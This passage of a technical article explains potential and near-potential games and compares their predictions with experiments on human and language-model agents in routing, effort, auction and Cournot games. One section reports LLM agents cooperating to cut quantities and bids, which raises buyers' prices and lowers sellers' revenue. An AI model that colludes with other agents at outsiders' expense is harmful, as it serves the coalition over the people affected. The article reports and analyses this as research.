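Every move is a best response that saves the driver 10 minutes, yet after six moves the drivers are back where they started. No function can decrease at every move in this cycle, so the game has no potential of any kind. It does have a good equilibrium, in which each driver is alone on their sensitive road and takes 10 minutes. The drivers miss it because of the order in which they move. If driver 3 had gone to B after the first move, instead of driver 2 going to C, they would have reached it.

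Igal Milchtaich showed in 1996 that such an escape always exists when each player uses one resource, all players can choose from the same resources, and extra users never reduce anyone's cost. The game then has an equilibrium without randomisation, and from any starting point some sequence of best responses leads to one. Drivers chosen at random to reconsider, one at a time, will eventually follow such a sequence. Milchtaich also proved that with only two resources, players who switch one at a time to lower their own costs always stop eventually, whatever order they move in.

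### Games that almost have a potential

Costs estimated from data will rarely satisfy the cycle condition exactly, even if the agents' true couplings do. A near-potential game has a function Φ whose change at every unilateral change is within α of the change in the mover's cost:

|[Φ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Φ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] − [Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)]| ≤ α.

At a minimum of Φ, no unilateral change lowers Φ, so none can lower the mover's cost by more than α. The minimum is therefore an approximate equilibrium.

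Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, show how to find such a function when each agent chooses a number from an interval. They use the same line integral that gives the exact potential in a potential game. If R is the length of the longest interval, the integral gives a near-potential function with

α = (R²/2) max Σⱼ |∂²Jᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ − ∂²Jⱼ/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ|,

where the maximum is over all agents i and all combinations of actions. The mismatched cross derivatives make the slope of Φ in agent i's action differ from the slope of Jᵢ by at most α/R. Since no move is longer than R, the error over a whole move is at most α.

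For the position example, let both positions lie between 0 and 3, and let the weights on distance be 1 and 1.1. The cross derivatives are −2 and −2.2, so

α = (3²/2) × 0.2 = 0.9.

This error is nearly half of agent 1's cost at equilibrium, which is about 1.87, although the weights differ by only 10%. Part of it comes from starting the integral at a corner of the square, and starting at the middle instead halves the error to 0.45. The larger problem is that the formula does not use the weighted potential that every such pair has, which would let the agents reach the exact equilibrium.

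#### When to stop updating

In a near-potential game, a move that gains an agent less than α might raise Φ, and a series of such moves could form a cycle. When agents take turns, Rokade and colleagues therefore have an agent switch to its best response only if it would gain more than α + ε. Each switch then lowers Φ by more than ε, so the switches must end. When they do, no agent can gain more than α + ε, which is 2α if ε equals α.

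When agents take gradient steps at the same time, each agent moves only while the slope of its own cost is steeper than 2α/R. Above that threshold, the slope of Φ points the same way and is at least half as steep. If step sizes are small enough and each agent's cost is convex in its own action, the agents reach a 2α-approximate equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

These rules can stop learning too early. In the position example with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agents start from (0, 3) and make one move each, to (1.5, 2.21). Agent 1 could still lower its cost by about 0.31 by moving again, but the rule prevents it. Without the rule, the agents would continue towards the exact equilibrium at about (0.97, 1.94).

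#### How large the error is in networks

Rokade and colleagues apply the method to networks in which agent i receives

−½xᵢ² + βᵢxᵢ + γxᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼxⱼ.

Here βᵢ is a personal bias, γ is the overall strength of influence, and Gᵢⱼ is agent j's influence on agent i. One example has four friends with influences between 0.90 and 0.99, and another adds an influential fifth member with influences of about 3. With γ = 1 and actions between −1 and 1, the paper reports an α of 0.33 for the first network and 0.35 for the second. The largest utilities are 3.30 and 12.48, so the 2α guarantee allows an unexploited gain of up to 20% of the largest utility in the first network and about 6% in the second. A sharper formula in the paper for payoffs of this kind gives about 0.16 for the four friends.

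The error can shrink as a network grows. If all N agents influence each other with strengths within 1/N² of 1, then α is at most 2/N. The results for purely random networks are less useful because they require the whole network to have, on average, either fewer than one link or fewer than one missing link.

In simulations with 100 agents, the turn-taking rule converged on all 100 test networks, while ordinary best responses converged on 89 within 10,000 iterations. Total payoffs were similar. The test provides little evidence about strong asymmetry because the average α was only 0.000078. Agents that ignore small gains also tend to stop sooner by design.

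Rokade and colleagues also bound the loss in total payoff at the maximum of their near-potential function. The best possible total is at most

(1 + 2|γ|)³/(1 − 2|γ|)²

times the total there. The ratio is 2.7 for γ = 0.1 and 13.5 for γ = 0.25. The bound requires γ to be below ½ in size, every influence to be at most 1/N, and the personal biases to be small enough. Neither of the two example networks qualifies. In the networks that do, as the paper notes, ordinary gradient steps already lead to a unique equilibrium, so agents don't need the stopping rules.

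### Splitting a game into two parts

When agents have finitely many actions, one can measure how much of a game behaves like a potential game. Candogan and colleagues proved that the changes in the movers' costs split in exactly one way into a potential part and a harmonic remainder. The potential part comes from the function Φ whose changes are the best least-squares fit to the movers' cost changes. The remainder circulates, with inflow equal to outflow at every combination of actions.

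Take the two drivers from the four-move test, who choose between roads A and B. Suppose driver 2 now needs 24 minutes instead of 20 when both drivers take road A. The changes round the loop then sum to 4 instead of zero. In a game with two agents and two actions each, the remainder is this sum divided equally among the four moves.

| Move | Change in mover's cost | Potential part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
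| Driver 1 goes to B | −5 | −6 | 1 |
| Driver 2 goes to B | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Driver 1 returns to A | −8 | −9 | 1 |
| Driver 2 returns to A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The potential part matches every change to within 1 minute, so this is a near-potential game with α = 1. In matching pennies, the potential part is zero, so the remainder is the whole game.

Bichler, Legacci and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn the split into a score between 0 and 1:

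potentialness = |potential part| / (|potential part| + |remainder|),

where the size of each part is the square root of its summed squares. The drivers' game scores 15.9/(15.9 + 2) ≈ 0.89. A potential game scores 1 and matching pennies scores 0.

Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games of each size and tested whether agents learned an equilibrium. The agents all updated at once, using exponential multiplicative weights with a slowly falling learning rate. Learning rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and usually converged in those above 0.6. Games with higher scores were also more likely to have a strict equilibrium without randomisation, the only kind this learning rule can converge to. Average scores fell as the number of agents or actions rose, so selfish learning is unlikely to work well in large games with no special structure.

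Auctions do have structure. Learning succeeded in first-price and second-price auctions but failed in the all-pay auction, where losing bidders also pay their bids. The all-pay auction had the lowest score, and the other two scored much higher. Bichler and colleagues then mixed the two parts of each game in different proportions. Above a certain score, each game had a strict equilibrium and learning converged. This threshold differed between games, so the score is a rough guide, and no single cut-off works for every game.

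The score also depends on the units in which agents measure their costs. Suppose two agents each incur a cost of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. This is a potential game with a score of 1. Tripling agent 1's costs doesn't change its preferences, and the game still has a weighted potential, but the score falls to 0.67. As the multiplier grows, the score approaches 0.5, a value at which random games often fail to converge. It therefore makes sense to look for weights first.

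Calculating the score takes a lot of computation for large groups. With the paper's method, ten agents with four actions each would need a matrix with about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ entries. A high score also doesn't mean that the outcome is good for the group, since the prisoner's dilemma scores 1.

### Learning a potential that fits near equilibrium

A function that fits every possible change may have a large α because of behaviour that the agents never end up using. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *NePPO*, look instead for a function that fits near the final policies. Their method, near-potential policy optimisation, repeats these steps:

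1. It proposes a function Φ and trains all the agents as a team whose common reward is Φ.
2. For each agent, it trains a best response to the team's policies, using the agent's own reward.
3. It adds the agent's gain from that best response to the fall in Φ that the switch causes. The largest such sum over all agents is the error.
4. It tries small changes to Φ in opposite directions and moves towards the one with the smaller error.

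If the team's policies are an equilibrium for Φ, neither part of the sum can be negative. So if the error is at most α, no agent can gain more than α, and the policies are an α-approximate equilibrium of the original game. Φ doesn't need to be accurate anywhere else, and the error can be zero even in games without a potential.

Kalanther and colleagues tested the method on games with two agents and two actions each, and varied the level of conflict from 0 to 1. At level 1, one agent's gain is always the other's loss. They compared the method with independent learning, in which each agent follows its own reward, and with a method that trains the agents to raise their total reward. The table gives the most that either agent could gain by changing its strategy alone.

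| Level of conflict | Training on the total | Independent learning | NePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | Did not converge | 0.036 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | Did not converge | 0.052 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | Did not converge | 0.034 |
| 1 | – | 0.011 | 0 |

In these tests, the candidate functions were

Φ = −(x − p)² − (y − q)²,

where x and y are the agents' probabilities of choosing their second action. The team's best policy is then always x = p and y = q, so adjusting p and q amounts to searching directly for an equilibrium. The results show that the search works in small games, but not that it finds a function describing the agents' incentives.

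NePPO also had the lowest error in a six-agent game where some agents collect food and others chase them. The most an agent could gain by switching was 11.14 with NePPO, 23.90 with independent learning and 51.78 with training on the total. These figures come from trained best responses, so the true gains could be larger. Kalanther and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the training converges.

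Agents can have less incentive to switch at an outcome that is worse for the group. In the game with conflict level 0, NePPO finds the equilibrium, where each agent receives 1. Training on the total payoff leads to payoffs of 0.5 and 1.75, which have a higher sum, but the first agent could gain by switching.

### Small asymmetries over many steps

In games that unfold over time, the effect of an asymmetry depends on how far it spreads through later states. Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, analyse a continuous-time relative of the position example. Each agent steers its own randomly drifting position and pays for effort, for missing its target at the end, and for squared distances from the others along the way. Its policy uses only its own position. If agent i puts weight ωᵢⱼ on its distance from agent j, the asymmetry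 is

A = maxᵢ Σⱼ |ωᵢⱼ − ωⱼᵢ|.

When A is zero, the game has an exact potential, and independent policy gradient converges to an equilibrium. The number of rounds grows as log(1/ε) for required accuracy ε, far more slowly than the 1/ε² bound for general Markov potential games. When A is positive, the agents reach an approximate equilibrium just as fast, with a remaining error of order NA² for N agents. Halving the asymmetry cuts the error bound to a quarter. The bound vanishes as the group grows if the mismatch within each pair shrinks faster than 1/N^1.5.

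In practice, learning did much better than this bound. Plank and Zhang simulated ten agents with random one-way links of weight 1. When each possible link was present with probability ½, an agent had a mismatched link with 4.5 of the other nine on average, so NA² was at least 200. Yet the policies came about as close to the exact equilibrium as in symmetric networks. As with the three agents in a cycle, the likely reason is that costs for effort and for missing the target restrain each agent, so the agents can converge even though their couplings don't match.

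*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies near-potential games with finitely many states and actions, where each agent sees the state and its own costs but not the other agents' actions. It bounds the most that any agent could gain by switching policies, averaged over the learning period. One part of the bound shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T rounds if agents keep their policies fixed while they collect samples, but only as T^(−2/15) over T steps if they update at every step of one continuous run. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing that part tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds in the first case and about 32 million times as many steps in the second.

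The other parts of the bound don't shrink with time. They come from α, from any lasting bias in the agents' cost estimates, and from how strongly one agent's action affects the next state. In general, the online analysis can amplify the part due to α. Etesami shows that α is instead added to the bound just once if the long-run near-potential is the discounted sum of a function of each step's state and actions.

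## Comparing the prediction with what people and language models do

The theory predicts where agents end up if each keeps improving its own outcome. Experimenters have tested this prediction on people and on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language-model agent receives the rules of a game and a record of past rounds as text, and replies with a choice. In the experiments below, the model doesn't change between rounds, so an agent can learn only from the text.

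### Three measurements on a running system

The first measurement is the largest gain any agent could make by a unilateral change:

G(x) = max [Jᵢ(x) − Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)], over all agents i and actions yᵢ.

G is zero at a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can gain by changing only its own action. The most an agent could gain from such a change is its regret. Calculating regret requires knowing how the agent would have done with actions it didn't take. A travel-time formula gives this for drivers on a road, but for a trained policy, someone has to train another policy to approximate the best response. If the approximation is poor, the estimate of G will be too low.

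The second measurement compares the change in each mover's cost with the change in Φ. Ordinary logs are little use for this because several agents usually move at once. An engineer can freeze all agents but one, let that one try some alternatives, and record the largest mismatch, which gives a lower limit for α. If there is no candidate for Φ, the engineer can add up the movers' cost changes around a loop of four moves to check whether an exact potential is possible.

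The third is the total cost divided by the lowest achievable total. It must be calculated from the actual costs in each round, because average traffic can look balanced even when every day is congested.

| Largest gain | Match with Φ | Total cost near the best | Total cost well above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Close | Selfish learning has produced the cooperation wanted | The agents are at a poor equilibrium, and more training won't help |
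| Large | Close | Something other than one-round self-interest holds the agents there | The update rule is failing, or the agents aren't pursuing their own costs |
| Small | Poor | The equilibrium is good, but the agents may not find it again after a disturbance | The equilibrium is poor, and charges could improve it and supply a potential |
| Large | Poor | The agents may soon leave a good outcome | The agents may be cycling, and no common function is there to stop them |

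The two drivers who keep switching together between identical roads have a total travel time twice the minimum. Either could save 10 minutes by switching alone, and the potential would change by exactly the same amount. The update rule therefore causes the problem, and changing the roads' travel times would be the wrong fix.

### Choosing how much effort to make

In 1990 John Van Huyck and colleagues published experiments on a game in which a group does only as well as its least hard-working member. Each person chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and, apart from a fixed payment, receives

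a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort).

If a is greater than b, every common effort level is an equilibrium. A player who works harder alone loses b without raising the minimum, and a player who works less alone saves b but loses a.

Monderer and Shapley analysed these experiments in their 1996 paper. The game has an exact potential, in payoff terms,

P = a × (lowest effort) − b × (sum of all efforts).

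When all n people choose effort e, the potential P is (a − nb)e. In the main experiments, groups of 14 to 16 people played with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. For 15 people, P is −1.3 if everyone chooses 1 and −9.1 if everyone chooses 7, so P is largest at the lowest effort. People moved towards the lowest effort, even though each person would receive 0.7 if everyone chose 7 and only 0.1 if everyone chose 1. When the experimenters set b to zero, P was largest at the highest effort, and people chose the highest effort.

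Noisy updating could explain this. If everyone is at effort 7 and one person slips to 6, that person loses 0.1, and each of the other 14 then gains 0.1 by following. For the group to return to 7, 14 people must each accept a loss of 0.1 before the last one gains anything. Goeree and Holt, who ran later experiments on similar games, list noisy equilibrium and noisy learning models among the ways to analyse them.

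Monderer and Shapley cautioned that the match between the potential and the experiments might be a coincidence. Simpler explanations also fit the results. Effort 1 guarantees a payoff of 0.1, whereas effort 7 yields −0.5 if anyone else chooses 1, so cautious people would choose 1 without any learning. When b is zero, effort 7 can't do worse than any other choice. A sharper test would compare values of b just below and just above a/n, which is about 0.013 for 15 people. The effort that maximises the potential is 7 below that threshold and 1 above it, although the risk to each person barely changes.

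Language models don't follow the same pattern. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Each of ten agents chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort minus its own, the same ratio of benefit to cost as in the human experiments. When all agents choose the same effort e, the potential is −8e, which is highest at zero. But in 64% of runs the agents came within 20% of 10, the best common effort.

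This is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems. The standard instructions said that everyone would do best if all players chose 10. A second version left this out, and the wording made no clear difference in a comparison that pooled six games, but pooling could have hidden an effect in this one. Also, the measure was average effort, not payoff. If nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average effort is 9 but the total payoff is −90, compared with 0 if nobody made any effort.

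Some small models may simply prefer large numbers, since they chose efforts of 9.9 or more but also took 9.5 to 10 tokens each in a game where cooperating meant taking fewer. In that game, ten agents share a pool of 100 tokens. Each can take up to 10, and the remainder is tripled and divided equally among them. Taking one more token raises an agent's payoff by 0.7 but lowers the group's total by 2. Several larger models took between 4.1 and 5.3 tokens. If every agent takes 5, the total payoff is 200, halfway between 100 at the equilibrium and the maximum of 300, but any one agent could gain 3.5 by taking 10 instead. The potential predicts the small models' choices well in this game, but the larger models cooperate more than it implies.

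### Eighteen drivers and a bridge

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues (2009) had groups of 18 people choose routes for 40 rounds. In the first game, each of two routes costs a driver 210 plus 10 for every driver on it. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each pays 300. The second game adds a free bridge, which lets a driver take the congestible half of each route and avoid both fixed charges of 210. Using the bridge saves a driver at least 30 whatever the others do, so at equilibrium all 18 use it and each pays 360.

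This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey worse. If the drivers start split nine and nine between the two original routes, Rosenthal's potential falls from 4,680 to 3,420 as they move to the bridge, while their total cost rises from 5,400 to 6,480. The total cost is lowest, at 5,360, when two to four drivers use the bridge. People came close to the prediction in both games. On average, 9.02 drivers took one route and 8.98 took the other in the first game, and 14.82 of the 18 used the bridge in the second.

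Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, repeated both games with 18 agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They varied whether each agent's history was a full transcript of the conversation or a short summary of each round, whether it gave payoffs or regrets, and whether it showed everyone's routes or only the agent's own. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

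| History given to each agent | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs and own route | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regrets and everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regrets and own route | 17.52 | 17.71 |

Agents given summaries, regrets and only their own routes came closest to equilibrium, closer than the human groups. But the comparison is uneven. Under the instructions, which Goodyear and colleagues adapted from the human experiment, each driver would learn its payoff and the number of drivers on every route. The language models did worse than people in the first-row treatments, which match that description most closely. Agents in the bottom rows had help because the experimenters gave them the regret for each choice, which already compares it with the best alternative and is always zero for a driver who takes the bridge.

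The figure of 4.74 is also close to the number that minimises total cost, but this doesn't indicate cooperation, since the numbers on the other two routes varied widely from round to round.

The first game had similar swings. Each route averaged roughly nine drivers in every treatment, but with full transcripts the quieter route held about 15% of the drivers in a typical round. At a split of 15 to 3, a driver on the busy route has a cost of 360 and could reduce it to 250 by switching alone. With summaries, the quieter route's share rose to about 40%. The agents had the same costs in every treatment, so the potential can't explain the difference.

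### When every agent expects the others to move

Newer models can still fail badly in a simple congestion game. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads. A road with a share s of the drivers takes 20 + 80s minutes, so everyone's journey takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly. Each agent saw its last five journeys, and the experimenters varied a daily message sent to all the agents.

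| Daily message | Average minutes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost everyone switches road every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | Smaller swings |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 | Near balance |
| The same, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 | About 96% stay on one road |

The first row shows the overshooting that occurs when agents all react to yesterday's traffic at once. The last row shows a different failure, in which agents stay on the crowded road. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on that road takes 95.2 minutes and would take 26.4 if it alone switched, but nearly all of them stayed, even when the experiment continued to round 100. The agents often mentioned other drivers switching when they explained their choices, although such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

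The proof that improvement lowers the potential compares one agent's options while the other agents' choices stay fixed. These agents seem to have assumed instead that the others were about to move to the empty road, so each avoided it. Since they all run the same model, they all made the same mistake. The three measurements are a largest gain of 69 minutes, an exact match with Φ, and a total travel time about 1.6 times the minimum.

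More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini but hurt GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. With low or medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini's average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes in the matching runs to between 70 and 75. GPT-6 Luna got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting, even without the warning. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) likewise reports that stronger models can worsen the collective outcome when resources are scarce. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted towards avoidance after the warning, but the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively, and neither model got stuck.

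Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning, which is what independent coin tosses would give. People varied a lot. Some habitually took the recommended road and others avoided it, and these habits may have balanced out. Ezaki and colleagues created some of this variety among agents by sending the warning to only 5 of 20 and travel times to the rest. The average was then 65 minutes, shorter than when either message went to all 20.

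*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at coordination. The type of coordination probably matters, because copies of one model can easily all choose effort 10 but need to choose differently from one another when there are two roads.

One way to make play more stable is to have a fixed rule, rather than the language model, set the size of each update. In Sun and Li's *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), one agent represents each group of similar travellers and keeps a probability for every route. When the model revised these probabilities itself, play stayed unstable. Sun and Li then had the model name only the routes to use more, and a fixed rule raised their probabilities by an amount that shrank over time.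 Play came close to equilibrium on all three networks tested. One of the two rules they used is a form of exponential multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate.

### Cooperation that the prompt describes

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents running Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In the resource-sharing game, agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity and pay their bids. With two agents who each value the whole capacity at 2, agent i receives

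2xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂) − xᵢ.

At the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5 and receive 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half the capacity each but receive 0.9.

The other is a Cournot game, the earlier game in which firms choose quantities. Two agents each choose a quantity xᵢ and receive xᵢ(15 − x₁ − x₂). At equilibrium, both choose 5 and receive 25. If both chose 3.75, each would receive about 28.1, the highest payoff they can both receive equally.

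Only the Cournot game has an exact potential. In the bidding game, the two cross derivatives have opposite signs unless the bids are equal, so the game doesn't have a weighted potential either. The agents still converge quickly to equilibrium when they take turns best-responding. If one agent bids 0.1, the successive replies are about 0.35, 0.49 and 0.50.

Yao and colleagues first instructed agents to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore the future. These agents converged to the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. Other agents had the goal of maximising their total payoff over all rounds, with no advice on how. They changed their actions very slowly, and their behaviour depended on where they started. When the instructions didn't mention the number of rounds, play was unstable and varied with the model.

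The cooperative prompt gave the agents much more guidance. The example for the bidding game explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, shares would stay the same and costs would fall. It made cooperation at low bids the goal and advised agents to bid well below the Nash equilibrium as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. With this prompt, the agents' total payoff approached the maximum.

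The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but it gives little evidence that the model would find one on its own. The agents with a long horizon and no advice are the closest thing to a control group, and they didn't reliably reach the best total. The agents did work out some details themselves. In one round of the bidding game, an agent that had bid 0.1 against 0.2 calculated that it was already better off than at equilibrium and kept its bid, expecting the other agent to lower its own.

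In the Cournot game, one agent cut its quantity from 5 to 4 in the second round. This lowered its own payoff from 25 to 24, and the potential, in payoff terms, fell by the same amount, from 75 to 74. The other agent's payoff rose to 30, and it soon cut its quantity too. By the fifth round both had reached 3.75. These quantities gave the highest total payoff, but they aren't a one-round equilibrium, because either agent could gain about 3.5 by switching alone to 5.625.

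Groups of more than two agents cooperated only when each agent could see the others' individual actions. When they saw only the sum of those actions, they behaved erratically, although the sum is all an agent needs to calculate its payoff and best response. Cooperation between two agents also broke down when one valued the good much more than the other, and both abruptly returned to best responses.

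As in the earlier example of three firms, this cooperation costs outsiders money. Lower bids reduce the revenue of the capacity's seller, and cutting quantities to 3.75 raises the price for buyers from 5 to 7.5.

### Why repeated play changes the prediction

In a single round, an agent that changes its action can assume that the others' actions stay the same. When agents remember earlier rounds, an action in one round can change what the others do in later rounds. Each agent is then choosing a rule for responding to the past, and a potential function for the single round isn't necessarily a potential function for the choice of rules.

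The Cournot game shows where the argument fails. In payoff terms, its potential is

P = 15(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂,

and agent 1's payoff is P plus x₂² − 15x₂. Agent 1 can't influence this extra term within a round. If agent 2 reacts to earlier rounds, however, agent 1 can influence the term in later ones. When both agents move from 5 to 3.75, P falls from 75 to 70.3, but the extra term rises from −50 to −42.2. Agent 1 gains 3.1 overall, entirely through the part that the one-round analysis leaves out.

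Suppose both agents choose 3.75 until someone deviates and then return to 5 for good. A deviation brings 31.6 once, followed by 25 per round instead of 28.1. If the probability of another round is always δ, cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (31.64 − 28.125)/(31.64 − 25) ≈ 0.53.

Above this value, two entirely selfish agents can cooperate indefinitely. Both playing 5 in every round is still an equilibrium, so repeated play allows more outcomes but doesn't guarantee a good one.

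In theory, a known final round removes the incentive to cooperate. Selfish agents would best-respond in the last round, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Yao and colleagues found that their agents followed this logic only near the end. In a ten-round game, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round nine, and in the last round play reached 5.25, the exact best response to 4.5.

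The agents also retaliated. When the experimenters made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure with aggregate information to a concern for fairness. Another possible explanation is that an agent that sees only the sum can't tell who deviated, so it can't retaliate without also hurting those who cooperated.

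A longer memory isn't enough to bring agents to the one-round equilibrium or the best total. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which language models coordinated better when they had a record of past play, but still departed from equilibrium. In the route-choice games, agents given the full transcript had the most history, and their play was among the least stable.

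The first measurement gives a cooperating Cournot agent a gain of 3.5 from deviating in one round, but the gain over the whole run may be negative. To check, an engineer would need to change one agent's policy, let the others react as they normally would, and compare that agent's costs over all the remaining rounds with and without the change. The one-round figure is still useful because it shows what an agent would gain if the others stopped retaliating or the run were about to end.

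### Who bears the cost of learning

None of the three measurements shows which players do better or worse. Ezaki and colleagues also ran the two-road game with mixed groups, all under the warning. With 15 language-model agents and 5 people, the average journey took 71 minutes, much shorter than the 96 minutes for 20 agents. But people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the agents avoided the recommended road while people increasingly took it. If all 15 agents use one road and all 5 people use the other, an agent could save 36 minutes by switching, but switching would only lengthen a person's journey. People who delegated their journey to one of these agents would, on average, have taken longer than those who drove themselves.

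Differences in learning speed can have a similar effect, as in the commuter simulations by Michailidis and colleagues, which ran 200 agents for 10,000 steps. Each agent kept an estimate of every route's cost and adjusted it after each journey. A higher learning rate gave more weight to recent experience. The researchers measured inequality as the difference in average travel cost between the two starting areas.

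On the invented network, inequality fluctuated around zero when commuters in both areas learned at the same rate. When commuters in one area learned faster, they had a lasting advantage, even though the total cost was about the same.

The simplified Amsterdam metro has a price of anarchy of 1 in each of its three versions, so its equilibria are efficient. Each new line also reduces inequality at equilibrium, from 27 to 13.75 and then to 4.52. However, learners didn't always achieve these gains. The last extension is a hypothetical link between the western line and Amstel station. Before it was added, total cost eventually reached its minimum even with unequal learning rates, though this could take thousands of steps. Afterwards, some combinations of rates left total cost permanently above the minimum, and in several cases the slower learners still had higher costs.
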